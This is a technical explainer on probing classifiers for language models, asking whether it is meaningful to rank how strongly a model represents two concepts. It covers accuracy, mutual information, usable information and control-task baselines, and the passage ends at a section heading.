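# Is it meaningful to say a model represents one concept more than another?

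## What a probe score is and what a comparison of two concepts assumes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries information about some property of the input. Probing began in the mid-2010s with grammar and word meaning, and researchers now also probe language models for truth, deception and the tendency to refuse a question. Each experiment yields a score. For example, a probe for democracy might be 96% correct and a probe for ambition 91%. Whether it is meaningful to say that the network represents democracy more strongly than ambition depends on what the score measures and on how much besides the concept changed between the two experiments.

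### Activations, concepts and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the activations, and the vector they form is the model's representation of the text at that point. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

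The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, and it allows for concepts that no human has a word for. A researcher can train a probe only for a property that somebody can label, so "concept" here means only a property of that kind, such as "this statement is true" or "this noun is plural".

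The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

s = w · h + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the representation, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The probe predicts that the concept is present when p exceeds 0.5. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, so it can detect only what such a boundary separates. A two-layer network used as a probe can detect more. The researcher chooses the probe family, which is the set of functions available to the probe.

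Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built a probe for ambition. They had a language model write short texts in matched pairs. In one text a character says "I aim to reach a million followers this year"; the matching text has the same sentence structure, but the speaker only wants the followers to see something. They prompted a second model to label every text and kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left 11,854 texts, half of them positive. They ran each text through Llama-3-8B and recorded the vector at the last token. They trained the probe on 70% of the texts, used 10% for validation and tested on the other 20%, about 2,370 texts. At layer 15 the probe labelled 91% of the test texts correctly. The probe has to be tested on new texts because, with 4,096 weights, it can memorize much of the training set.

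Belinkov's critical survey of the field, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces probing to two papers from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Belinkov noticed that researchers took a good score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these words. He also asked whether a score of 87.8 is high. This is hard to answer because the score, as he writes it, is a function of the probe, the network and the data used to train each.

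### The scores and their units

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, and it is easy to misread when the labels are unbalanced. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a probe on Qwen3-1.7B that separates questions the model refused from questions it answered wrongly. The probe identified 122 of the 147 refusals and 369 of the 402 wrong answers, an accuracy of 89.4%. Always guessing "wrong answer", without using the activations, would score 73.2%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, is 87.4% for the probe and 50% for always guessing "wrong answer".

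The problem gets worse with rarer labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes on video models to predict whether the footage so far contains enough evidence to answer a question. In seven of its test sets, the footage was sufficient in only 13% to 29% of examples. On those sets, even the best possible cut-off on the probe's output beat always guessing "not ready" by at most 2.8 percentage points.

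AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The refusal probe has an AUROC of 0.944, which means that if every refusal is paired with every wrong answer, the refusal gets the higher output in about 94% of the pairs. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for when a model should intervene in a conversation, uses AUROC as its main measure because always guessing the more common label already gives high accuracy on that task.

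Some concepts are quantities, such as a date or a map coordinate. Researchers score probes for these with R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the target. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies and probed them for a hidden quantity, the amount by which the studies' true effects differ. The R-squared was 0.64, so the probe's mean squared error was 36% of the error from always guessing the average.

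Log-loss depends on the probability p that the probe assigns to the correct label. The loss on one example is −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 6.6 bits for p = 0.01, so a confident mistake adds a large loss. The probe's log-loss is the average over the test set.

Label entropy is the log-loss of the best forecaster who knows the proportions of the labels and nothing else:

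H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

An evenly split yes-or-no concept has an entropy of 1 bit. The refusal labels, which are split 27% to 73%, have 0.84 bits, and a label that is positive 13% of the time has 0.56 bits. A choice among 1,000 equally common words has 9.97 bits. A label's entropy is the uncertainty we start with, so it is also the most uncertainty that any representation can remove.

### One concept in two places, or two concepts in one place

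A within-concept comparison holds the labels and the test texts fixed and changes the representation. For example, "What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector" (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) compares sentence vectors from networks of the same type trained on different tasks. The word-content probe had to identify which of 1,000 words each sentence contained. It scored 17.5% on vectors from a network trained to reproduce its input, 58.3% on vectors from one trained to translate English into French, and 87.3% on vectors from one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences, the labels and the type of probe were the same each time, so the differences come from the networks.

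Comparisons across layers also compare representations on a single property. Alain and Bengio found that classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear probe at deeper layers. Barez and colleagues include "comparing encoding strength across layers" in their list of appropriate uses of probing, but do not list comparing two concepts. Belinkov concludes that probing supports relative claims, and the ranking he writes out is of two representations on one property.

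Even here, scores are comparable only if the data stay the same. When Garg made the simulated studies noisier, the R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.34, although the network and target were unchanged.

A between-concept comparison keeps the representation and changes the concept, and the concept never changes alone. Take the translation-trained network again. Its vectors gave 58.3% on word content and 73.7% on a word-order task, in which the probe must tell an intact sentence from one with two neighboring words swapped. By accuracy, the network represents word order better. But several other things differ between these two numbers:

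- The number of labels went from 1,000 to 2, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand on word content and half the time on word order.
- The label entropy went from 9.97 bits to 1 bit.
- The sentences changed. Every word-content sentence contains exactly one of the 1,000 target words, while the word-order set includes sentences that the researchers damaged on purpose.
- The best possible score changed too, from 100% to about 98%, because some swapped sentences still read as acceptable English. Across all ten tasks that Conneau and colleagues designed, their estimates of this upper bound run from 81.2% to 100%.

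The order reverses when the scores are measured in bits. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, and a probe that is right 58.3% of the time about 1,000 equally common words must carry at least 4.8 bits about the word. The word-order probe can carry at most 1 bit, even with perfect accuracy. Accuracy is a sensible measure of how often a user of the probe would be right, and bits of how much information the vector contains.

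Giving every concept the same kind of label may not solve this problem. Abdelwahab and colleagues used yes-or-no labels for four concepts, with equal numbers of each answer, so the labels for each concept had an entropy of 1 bit. They also varied the size of the probe by compressing the activations to a few main directions before training. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B.

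| Weights in the probe | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74 | 61 | 72 | 74 |
| 40 | 78 | 73 | 74 | 82 |
| 80 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 87 |
| 4,096 | 91 | 90 | 96 | 95 |

The full probe scores five points higher on democracy than on ambition, but a probe with 40 weights scores four points lower. This reversal is only suggestive, because the democracy scores have a standard deviation of up to 3 points between training runs, and at the last layer democracy scores higher at both probe sizes. The labels also differ in quality. The model that assigned them agreed with people on 98% of the ambition examples checked and 92% of the democracy examples. A probe that matches 96% of the democracy labels is therefore probably reproducing some of the labelling model's errors, and those matches are hard to count as a stronger representation of democracy.

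Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, remove still more of the differences. They trained one linear probe to sort word pairs into five equally large classes: synonyms, antonyms, pairs in which the second word is more general (hypernyms), pairs in which it is more specific (hyponyms), and unrelated words. They conclude that antonymy is the easiest relation to decode and synonymy the hardest in all three models they studied. Antonymy does score highest in all three, with an accuracy of 0.91 averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence that synonymy is the hardest is weaker. On Llama, hypernyms average 0.66, below the 0.72 for synonyms, and the two are about equal at their best layers, at 0.75 and 0.74. Unrelated pairs average 0.86, higher than every relation except antonymy. This is more likely to be because unrelated words are easy to tell from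 the other four classes than because the model represents the absence of a relation more strongly than it represents synonymy. If so, each score depends on which other classes the researchers included.

### A question about measurement

Garg writes that a probe score "has no fixed meaning". To test a ranking of two concepts against this complaint, one can check what quantity it compares, in what unit, and whether another choice that was equally reasonable beforehand would have reversed the order. A ranking that reverses between accuracy and bits, or between a probe with 40 weights and one with 4,096, may still be true of one particular measurement. It is then a mistake to leave out the measurement and say only that the model represents one concept more.

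The literature offers five ways to supply the missing quantity. Usable information ranks concepts by how many bits a representation cuts from the best log-loss that a given probe family can reach. Control baselines subtract what the probe or the words of the text would achieve anyway; selectivity, for example, subtracts the probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels. Normalization expresses a score as a share of the headroom, the gap between what simple inputs already predict and what the full input could. Researchers can also measure how much of the variation in the activations is associated with the concept, rather than how well a probe predicts it. Causal methods alter the concept inside the network and rank concepts by how much the network's behavior changes. Skeptics argue that two concepts share no common unit, so only comparisons within a single concept are meaningful.

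## Information theory's two answers: no ranking at all, or a ranking relative to a probe

The translation-trained network that Conneau and colleagues tested represents word order better than word content when measured by accuracy, but worse when measured in bits. Information theory defines bits without reference to a probe, but taken literally, that definition ranks concepts in an order that doesn't depend on the network at all. Under a newer definition, the ranking does depend on the network, but it also depends on the probe family.

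### Mutual information and the sentence

Claude Shannon's information theory measures what one variable reveals about another by how much uncertainty it removes. For a concept Y and a representation R, the mutual information is

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the label entropy, and H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows R and has unlimited computation. A representation that determines every label carries H(Y) of information about the labels, and one that is independent of them carries none.

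Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality. For any function g,

I(Y; g(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

Anyone who has R can compute g(R), so processing R with g can lose information about Y but cannot add any.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between a model's representations, R, and the labels, Y. Nobody can compute the conditional entropy H(Y | R) for real activations, but a probe's average log-loss is never below it. Subtracting that loss from the label entropy H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however large, although many prefer simple ones.

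They then used the same definition to question whether probing makes sense. Their argument concerns BERT, a language model from Google, and has four steps:

1. The network computes R from the sentence S, so R is a function of S. By the data-processing inequality, I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S).
2. Assume that no two sentences produce the same representation. The possible sentences are countable and the possible vectors are not, so an exact coincidence has a probability of practically zero.
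3. R then identifies the sentence, which makes S a function of R. The inequality now runs the other way, and I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; R).
4. The two quantities are equal. The representation holds exactly as much information about the concept as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under this definition, because we already know the answer. We would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

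The weak point of the 2020 argument was that it assumed step 2. It also left out the limited precision with which computers store numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved step 2 for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama. They showed that, with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last token. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a real-analytic function of the network's weights, which is a kind of smooth function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. It isn't zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initialization almost surely misses the thin set, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

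Limited precision does not seem to solve this problem for probing either. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. Storing each weight in only 4 bits also produced no collisions. An engineer could force a collision, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary exactly the same starting vector, but ordinary training does not do this.

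### What Shannon information ranks

If the text determines the label, then H(Y | R) is zero and the mutual information equals the label entropy. For the balanced concepts of Abdelwahab and colleagues, Llama-3-8B therefore holds exactly 1 bit each about ambition, democracy and envy. If the text leaves some uncertainty about the label, we subtract that uncertainty from the label entropy. Both quantities depend only on the texts and labels, so ranking concepts by Shannon information ranks the datasets and doesn't measure anything about the network.

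Shannon information must put one concept above another in one kind of case. If a coarse label is a function of a fine one, as "animal" is of "horse", the data-processing inequality guarantees that a network carries at least as many bits about the fine label as about the coarse one. Accuracy tends to be higher for the coarse label, because anyone who names the right species has also named the right kingdom. This ranking by information again comes from the labels, so it would be the same for every network.

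This argument also rules out comparisons between networks and between layers. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers networks at random initialization, so an untrained transformer holds as much Shannon information about democracy as a trained one. Every layer from which the text can still be identified also holds the same amount. Conneau and colleagues found a wide gap in word-content scores between networks, but if each sentence has its own vector in every network, that gap would reflect no difference in information. Most researchers would still want to treat the gap as meaningful, since it shows that training on one task made the words much easier to recover than training on another.

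Pimentel and colleagues found the same gap in their own experiments. They probed a multilingual version of BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For comparison, they probed fastText word embeddings, which ignore the sentence around each word. In theory, BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information, because they identify the sentence and therefore the word. But in six of the eleven languages, the probe did slightly worse on BERT's vectors. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite dataset, and conclude that the field needs a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

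A formula from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarizes, shows where ease of extraction comes in. It splits a probe's expected log-loss into three parts:

log-loss = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + probe error

The probe error is the distance between the probe's forecasts and the best possible forecasts from R. When the text determines the label, the first two terms cancel and the whole log-loss is probe error. So if one concept has a higher loss than another, it is only because the probe's forecasts for it are further from the best possible ones. This error depends on how the network arranges its activations as well as on the probe, so it is not, as a skeptic might argue, a measure of the probe alone. The arrangement of activations is what most people mean when they say that a network represents a concept well.

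### Blackwell's order and the shared unknown

Another skeptical argument would hold even if networks did lose information. Statisticians and economists have a standard definition, due to David Blackwell, of when one source of information is better than another. In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a signal assigns each possible state of the world a probability distribution over what an observer will see. One signal is a garbling of another if we can produce it by adding noise to the other's output, without looking at the state again.

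Blackwell's theorem, in the version of Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, concerns two signals about the same unknown. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

- The worse signal is a garbling of the better one.
- A decision-maker with the better signal can expect to do at least as well in every decision, whatever the payoffs and whatever the probabilities of the states.

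The order is partial, so for many pairs of signals neither is better. A signal that is better in Blackwell's sense always carries at least as much mutual information, but the converse fails, as Rauh and colleagues prove with a small example. An unknown takes the value A or B with probability 3/8 each and C with probability 1/4. The decision-maker has two actions, one that earns a reward of 1 only if the value is B and one that earns 1 only if it is C. The best expected reward is 1/2 with the first of two signals and 3/8 with the second, although the first carries 0.31 bits about the unknown and the second carries 0.66. The second signal is very good at recognizing A, but this doesn't help the decision-maker because neither action earns anything when the value is A.

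So even for a single unknown, more bits need not mean more useful information. Comparing two concepts is harder still, because there is one source and two unknowns, and Blackwell's theorem does not apply. Its garbling test is whether noise could turn one signal into the other in each state, so both signals must be about the same states, and "ambition is present" and "democracy is present" are different states.

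One could arbitrarily pair the two concepts' states, matching present with present and absent with absent, but the result depends on the pairing. Rauh and colleagues consider a signal that reports one of two states without error and the other correctly 90% of the time. They compare it with the same signal after swapping the two states. Neither is a garbling of the other, and in the decision they examine, the expected payoffs are 1.4 and 1.45. Since swapping the states of a single concept can make two signals incomparable, an arbitrary pairing of the states of two different concepts is unlikely to tell us much about which is represented more.

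The alternative is to choose a decision and a payoff for each concept. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* works out the simplest case, where naming the correct one of two equally likely states earns 1. A signal that is right with probability q is then worth q − 1/2, since guessing already earns 1/2. The full probes of Abdelwahab and colleagues would be worth 0.41 for ambition and 0.46 for democracy. If a correct answer about ambition is worth twice as much to the user, the order reverses, with ambition at 0.82 and democracy at 0.46. Rankings of concepts can still be meaningful, but they need a payoff rule from outside the network.

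### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, kept Shannon's structure and dropped the observer with unlimited computing power. Their starting point is a predictive family V, the set of forecasting functions that an observer may use. Each function in V turns a representation into a probability for every label, and it also gives a forecast when it receives no input, which they write as ∅. They define three quantities:

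H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) over all f in V

H_V(Y | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f[R](Y) over all f in V

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

The first is the best log-loss the family can reach without seeing the representation, and the second is the best it can reach with it. Their difference is the usable information, also called V-information. (Strictly, each "lowest" value is one that the family can approach as closely as we like, even if no single function attains it.)

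Xu and colleagues put one condition on the family V, which they call optional ignorance. For every forecast that a member of V can make, V must also contain a member that makes that forecast for every input. A linear probe meets this condition because its weights can all be set to zero, and the constant b can then reproduce the proportions of the labels. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero when the representation has no bearing on the concept.

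Suppose a representation has only two activations, a and b, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. One concept is "a is positive" and another is "a and b have the same sign". The representation determines both labels, and each label has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit for each concept. A linear probe can predict the first concept as confidently as we like, so its usable information is also 1 bit. For the second concept, the best a linear probe can do is assign a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is 0.

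If we add a layer that computes the product a × b, a linear probe on that layer can recover the full bit about the second concept, because the product is +1 exactly when the signs agree. The layer has increased the usable information, whereas by the data-processing inequality no layer can increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give encryption as another example. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about any label, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a program that reads English can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore raises the usable information from almost zero. They consider this a strength of the definition, since a deep network's layers are meant to turn raw input into features that make prediction easy.

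*Represented but Ignored* (2026) relies on this property to examine why language models that take audio input often fail to act on prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. It measures usable information about prosodic labels at the position where the model begins its answer. A reversible scrambling of the activations would destroy this usable information but leave the mutual information unchanged. The measure can therefore distinguish cues that a simple probe can read but the model ignores from cues encoded in a form that no simple probe can read.

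Unlike mutual information, which is the same between R and Y in either direction, usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, cryptographers assume, practically impossible to reverse. An observer limited to fast algorithms can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. Probing measures how well the label can be predicted from the representation, which is different from how well 4,096 activations can be predicted from a single yes-or-no label.

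If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Enlarging the probe family can't raise the best achievable log-loss. For two balanced concepts whose labels the text determines, both values therefore climb towards 1 bit as the family grows, and the gap between them closes. The skeptic's tie is this limit, so the two concepts can be ranked only with families that stop short of it.

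The other special case concerns quantities such as dates. If the probe's forecasts are bell curves centred on a linear function of the representation, with the fixed width that Xu and colleagues choose, then usable information, measured with natural logarithms, equals R-squared multiplied by the variance of the target. The variance depends on the unit of measurement, so recording the same dates in months instead of years multiplies the usable information by 144 but leaves R-squared unchanged. If the probe also fits the width of its bell curves, the usable information is −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits, whatever the unit. For the R-squared of 0.64 in Garg's experiment, that is 0.74 bits.

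To estimate usable information, a researcher trains one probe with log-loss on the representation and another that sees only the label proportions, then subtracts the first probe's loss on new data from the second's. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows, provided the family of probes has limited complexity. The guarantee is loose at the dataset sizes common in probing. With about 8,300 training texts, as in the ambition experiment, and a probe that never assigns a probability below 1%, the sampling-error part of their bound is 0.4 bits at 95% confidence, before adding the part that depends on the family's complexity. Actual errors are normally much smaller than worst-case bounds, but a lead of a few hundredths of a bit means little without repeated training runs.

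Usable information answers the first skeptical argument, because its value changes with the network, the layer and the training. But the definition doesn't determine which V to choose. Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes have one advantage, which is that they show whether the information is in a form that later parts of a system could easily use. That is a reason to choose a V that resembles whatever actually uses the representation. A linear probe resembles some users, such as a monitor that multiplies the activations by a fixed list of weights. It resembles the remaining layers of the network less closely, because they are not linear.

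### Is a bit about one concept worth a bit about another?

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) made the strongest claim for bits as a common scale, writing that the unit allows "standardized comparisons across models and datasets". Their main argument is that the accuracy of blind guessing varies between datasets, whereas usable information is always zero when the input has no bearing on the label, so the scale has the same minimum for every task.

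Their framework lets us compare different models on the same data, different datasets for the same model family, and different inputs for the same labels and model family. The last comparison is the easiest to interpret. In a set of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text held 0.724 bits of information about the label that BERT could use. After they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. Both numbers measure information about the same labels for the same posts, so it makes sense to say that those words supply about two thirds of the usable information.

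Comparing two concepts in one representation is a case of comparing datasets. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) restates the rule for such comparisons, which is that the data may change if the family V stays the same. A family consists of functions that output probabilities for a particular set of labels, so two linear probes can belong to different families. On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe for a yes-or-no concept has 4,096 weights, while one for 1,000 words has about 4 million. V can be the same only for concepts with the same number of labels.

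The maximum possible score also differs between tasks. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared BERT's results on two datasets: SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoLA, where it decides whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT extracted more bits from SNLI, and they describe CoLA as seemingly the harder task. The averages for the three SNLI labels ranged from 1.06 to 1.31 bits. A yes-or-no label cannot yield more than 1 bit, so CoLA would have come out as harder even if BERT had judged every sentence perfectly.

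Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how this affects a ranking of two concepts. They probed for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. They meant to estimate Shannon information, but their probes were finite networks, so the results also estimate usable information for such probes. The table gives the estimates, in bits, for four of the eleven languages.

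| Language | Part of speech: entropy | Uncertainty left | Removed | Dependency label: entropy | Uncertainty left | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 3.38 | 4.48 | 0.45 | 4.03 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 2.71 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 3.77 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 2.67 | 3.95 | 1.12 | 2.83 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 2.57 | 3.78 | 1.17 | 2.61 |

In all eleven languages, the probe removed more bits of uncertainty about dependency labels than about parts of speech, but it also left more uncertainty about dependency labels. So dependency labels rank first if we measure how much uncertainty BERT's vectors remove, but second if we measure how little remains. The probes for dependency labels also received the vectors of two words instead of one, and in English they chose among 48 labels instead of 16.

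The reason for the split is that the label entropy counts towards the result. For two concepts Y₁ and Y₂,

I_V(R → Y₁) − I_V(R → Y₂) = [H_V(Y₁) − H_V(Y₂)] − [H_V(Y₁ | R) − H_V(Y₂ | R)]

The first bracket depends only on the labels, and only the second involves the network. When the two entropies are equal, as for the four balanced concepts of Abdelwahab and colleagues, the first bracket is zero and the ranking in bits is the same as the ranking by log-loss.

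For any concept, one usable bit from a representation doubles the probability that the best probe gives to the correct label, taking the geometric mean over examples. This raises the probability from 1/2 to 1 for an evenly split yes-or-no concept, which removes all uncertainty about the label, but only from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 for a choice among 1,000 equally likely words, which leaves most of the uncertainty in place. The two gains are equal under the logarithmic score, but whether they are equally useful depends on what someone wants to do with the information, as it did under Blackwell's order. Ranking concepts in bits therefore means choosing the logarithmic score for all of them.

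Ethayarajh and colleagues also measure single examples. The pointwise V-information of an example with representation r and correct label y is

PVI(r → y) = log₂ (g′[r](y) / g[∅](y))

Here g′ is the best forecaster that uses the representation, and g is the best one that does not. The average over all examples is the usable information. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, a probe that assigns the correct label 90% probability scores 0.85 bits, and one that assigns it 1% scores −5.6 bits. The hardest CoLA sentence for BERT was "Wash you!", which the dataset labels as ungrammatical. Its value of −4.6 bits means that BERT assigned the correct label about 1/25 of the probability that the label proportions alone would give it.

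They noticed that forecasts on SNLI, CoLA and MultiNLI (a more varied version of SNLI) start to go wrong at a similar value, around half a bit, and they took this as support for comparing datasets in bits. Arithmetic explains part of the agreement. With three equally common labels, a forecast must be right once it gives the correct label a probability above 1/2, which is 0.58 bits above the starting value of 1/3. With two equally common labels, as in a balanced yes-or-no concept, the switch from wrong to right comes at exactly 0 bits, so half a bit is not a general threshold.

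The pointwise value of a single example also depends on the dataset it belongs to. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "That was great!", which could come from a set of restaurant reviews or a set of film reviews. The label is positive in both, but the pointwise value should differ because the forecasters are trained on different data. This also affects any two concepts with separate sets of texts, such as ambition and democracy, even when the probe family and label balance match.

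The amount of training also affects estimates of usable information. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds, the estimates fell to their lowest point by the end, while accuracy on new examples had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models gave the correct labels lower probability well before they began to predict wrong ones. Training the probe for one concept too long could therefore reverse a ranking in bits while barely changing the accuracy.

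Frey and Ethayarajh's use of the scale shows that a number of bits is hard to interpret on its own. They studied product listings on the online marketplace Etsy and measured how well the text predicts whether an AI shopping agent would select the product. The usable information rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT. To convey the size of this change, they add that it is over 40% of the largest possible increase.

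### One concept in two representations

Comparisons of usable information are easier to justify when the concept stays fixed. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed one target through the layers of several language models. The target was the answer supported by a passage in the prompt, which may contradict what the model learned in training. Because the target is the same at every layer, H_V(Y) cancels, and the change in usable information from one layer to the next depends only on the change in log-loss. In the Llama models, usable information was generally higher in intermediate layers than in the final one. It rose through several layers and then levelled off or fell.

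Instead of training a probe, Yuan and colleagues applied the model's own output step to each intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens. This is a natural choice of V, since the final layer does pass through that step. But a single fixed function cannot ignore its input, so it fails the condition of optional ignorance, and the guarantee that information is never negative no longer applies. A drop at later layers could also mean that the information has moved into a form that this function decodes poorly. The differences between layers still validly measure how much better the model's output step predicts the answer from one layer than from another.

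A conditional version of the measure counts only what a representation adds to something the observer already has. Garg credits Hewitt and colleagues (2021) with using it to find how much a layer adds to the word embeddings. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) used the conditional version to build a general theory of comparing representations. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if an observer who has either one gains no usable information about the task from the other. The two are representationally similar if the observer can reconstruct each from the other.

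Researchers usually test functional similarity by stitching, which means passing one network's activations through a small trained converter into the upper part of another network. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the extra log-loss after stitching, compared with the second network running on its own activations, equals the usable information that the second network's activations add to the first's. Here the family V consists of the second network's upper part, with or without a permitted converter in front of it. They tested the theory on 58 image-recognition models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so a single successful stitch does not show that two representations are equivalent.

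Almudévar and Ortega converted one representation into another using three families of maps: rotations only, rotations with rescaling, and any linear map with a constant added. As the theory predicts, measured similarity depended on the family, and it rose with each larger family for every pair of layers. Two popular similarity scores, CKA and RSA, closely tracked the version with rotations and rescaling, with R-squared values of 0.94 and 0.91. On this evidence, each score amounts to a choice of V that its users seldom state, even though it looks like a neutral description of geometry. Almudévar and Ortega reject the idea of a universal similarity score and ask researchers to choose the family that suits their application.

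In one experiment, they did change the task. They used the same trained networks to measure similarity on two sets of labels from CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 fine classes are grouped into 20 broader ones. Apart from rare exceptions, which they attribute to noise in training, two representations were at least as similar on the broad classes as on the fine ones. Their proof of this pattern requires that the broad label be a function of the fine one and that V can merge the fine labels into the broad ones. Neither ambition nor democracy is a function of the other, and the same is true of most pairs of concepts that researchers want to rank. They also tested only image models, none of them transformers, and leave open whether the results extend to language.

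## The control view: subtract what the probe or the words already supply

A probe can score well on a concept that the network hasn't computed. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech can do well by memorizing each word's tag from its training data. Researchers use a control baseline to estimate what such a shortcut would score, then subtract that from the probe's score. This is a good test of a single result but is less useful for ranking two concepts, because the shortcut raises the score more for some concepts than for others.

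### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy shows that the representation encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. To estimate how much a probe can learn by itself, they invented control tasks. These keep the texts and possible answers of the real task but give each word a random answer that stays the same wherever the word appears. In a control task for part-of-speech tagging, every "dog" might be labeled a preposition and every "of" a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label.

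They applied this to two tasks. The tagging task has 45 tags, and they drew the random tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones. In the other task, the probe must find each word's head, the word it attaches to in the sentence's grammatical tree (a subject, for example, attaches to its verb). For the control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three behaviors: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They didn't use a fixed random position because sentences differ in length.

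Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 40,000 training sentences. They compared simple probes with networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The simple probe was linear for tagging and bilinear for attachment, where it scored each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix of weights. The table gives the results in percent.

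| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Attachment | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Attachment | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Attachment | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

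On part-of-speech tagging, the three probes are almost equally accurate, but the two larger ones also learned over 92% of the random labels, so their accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer of the one-layer network from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it did not help.

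Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is a large part of knowing a language. They note that the best possible probe for a control task is a look-up table, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing. This is a fair objection to using selectivity to choose probes. It matters less if the control is only a warning, since a high control score shows that memorization could explain the result but doesn't prove that it does.

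### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

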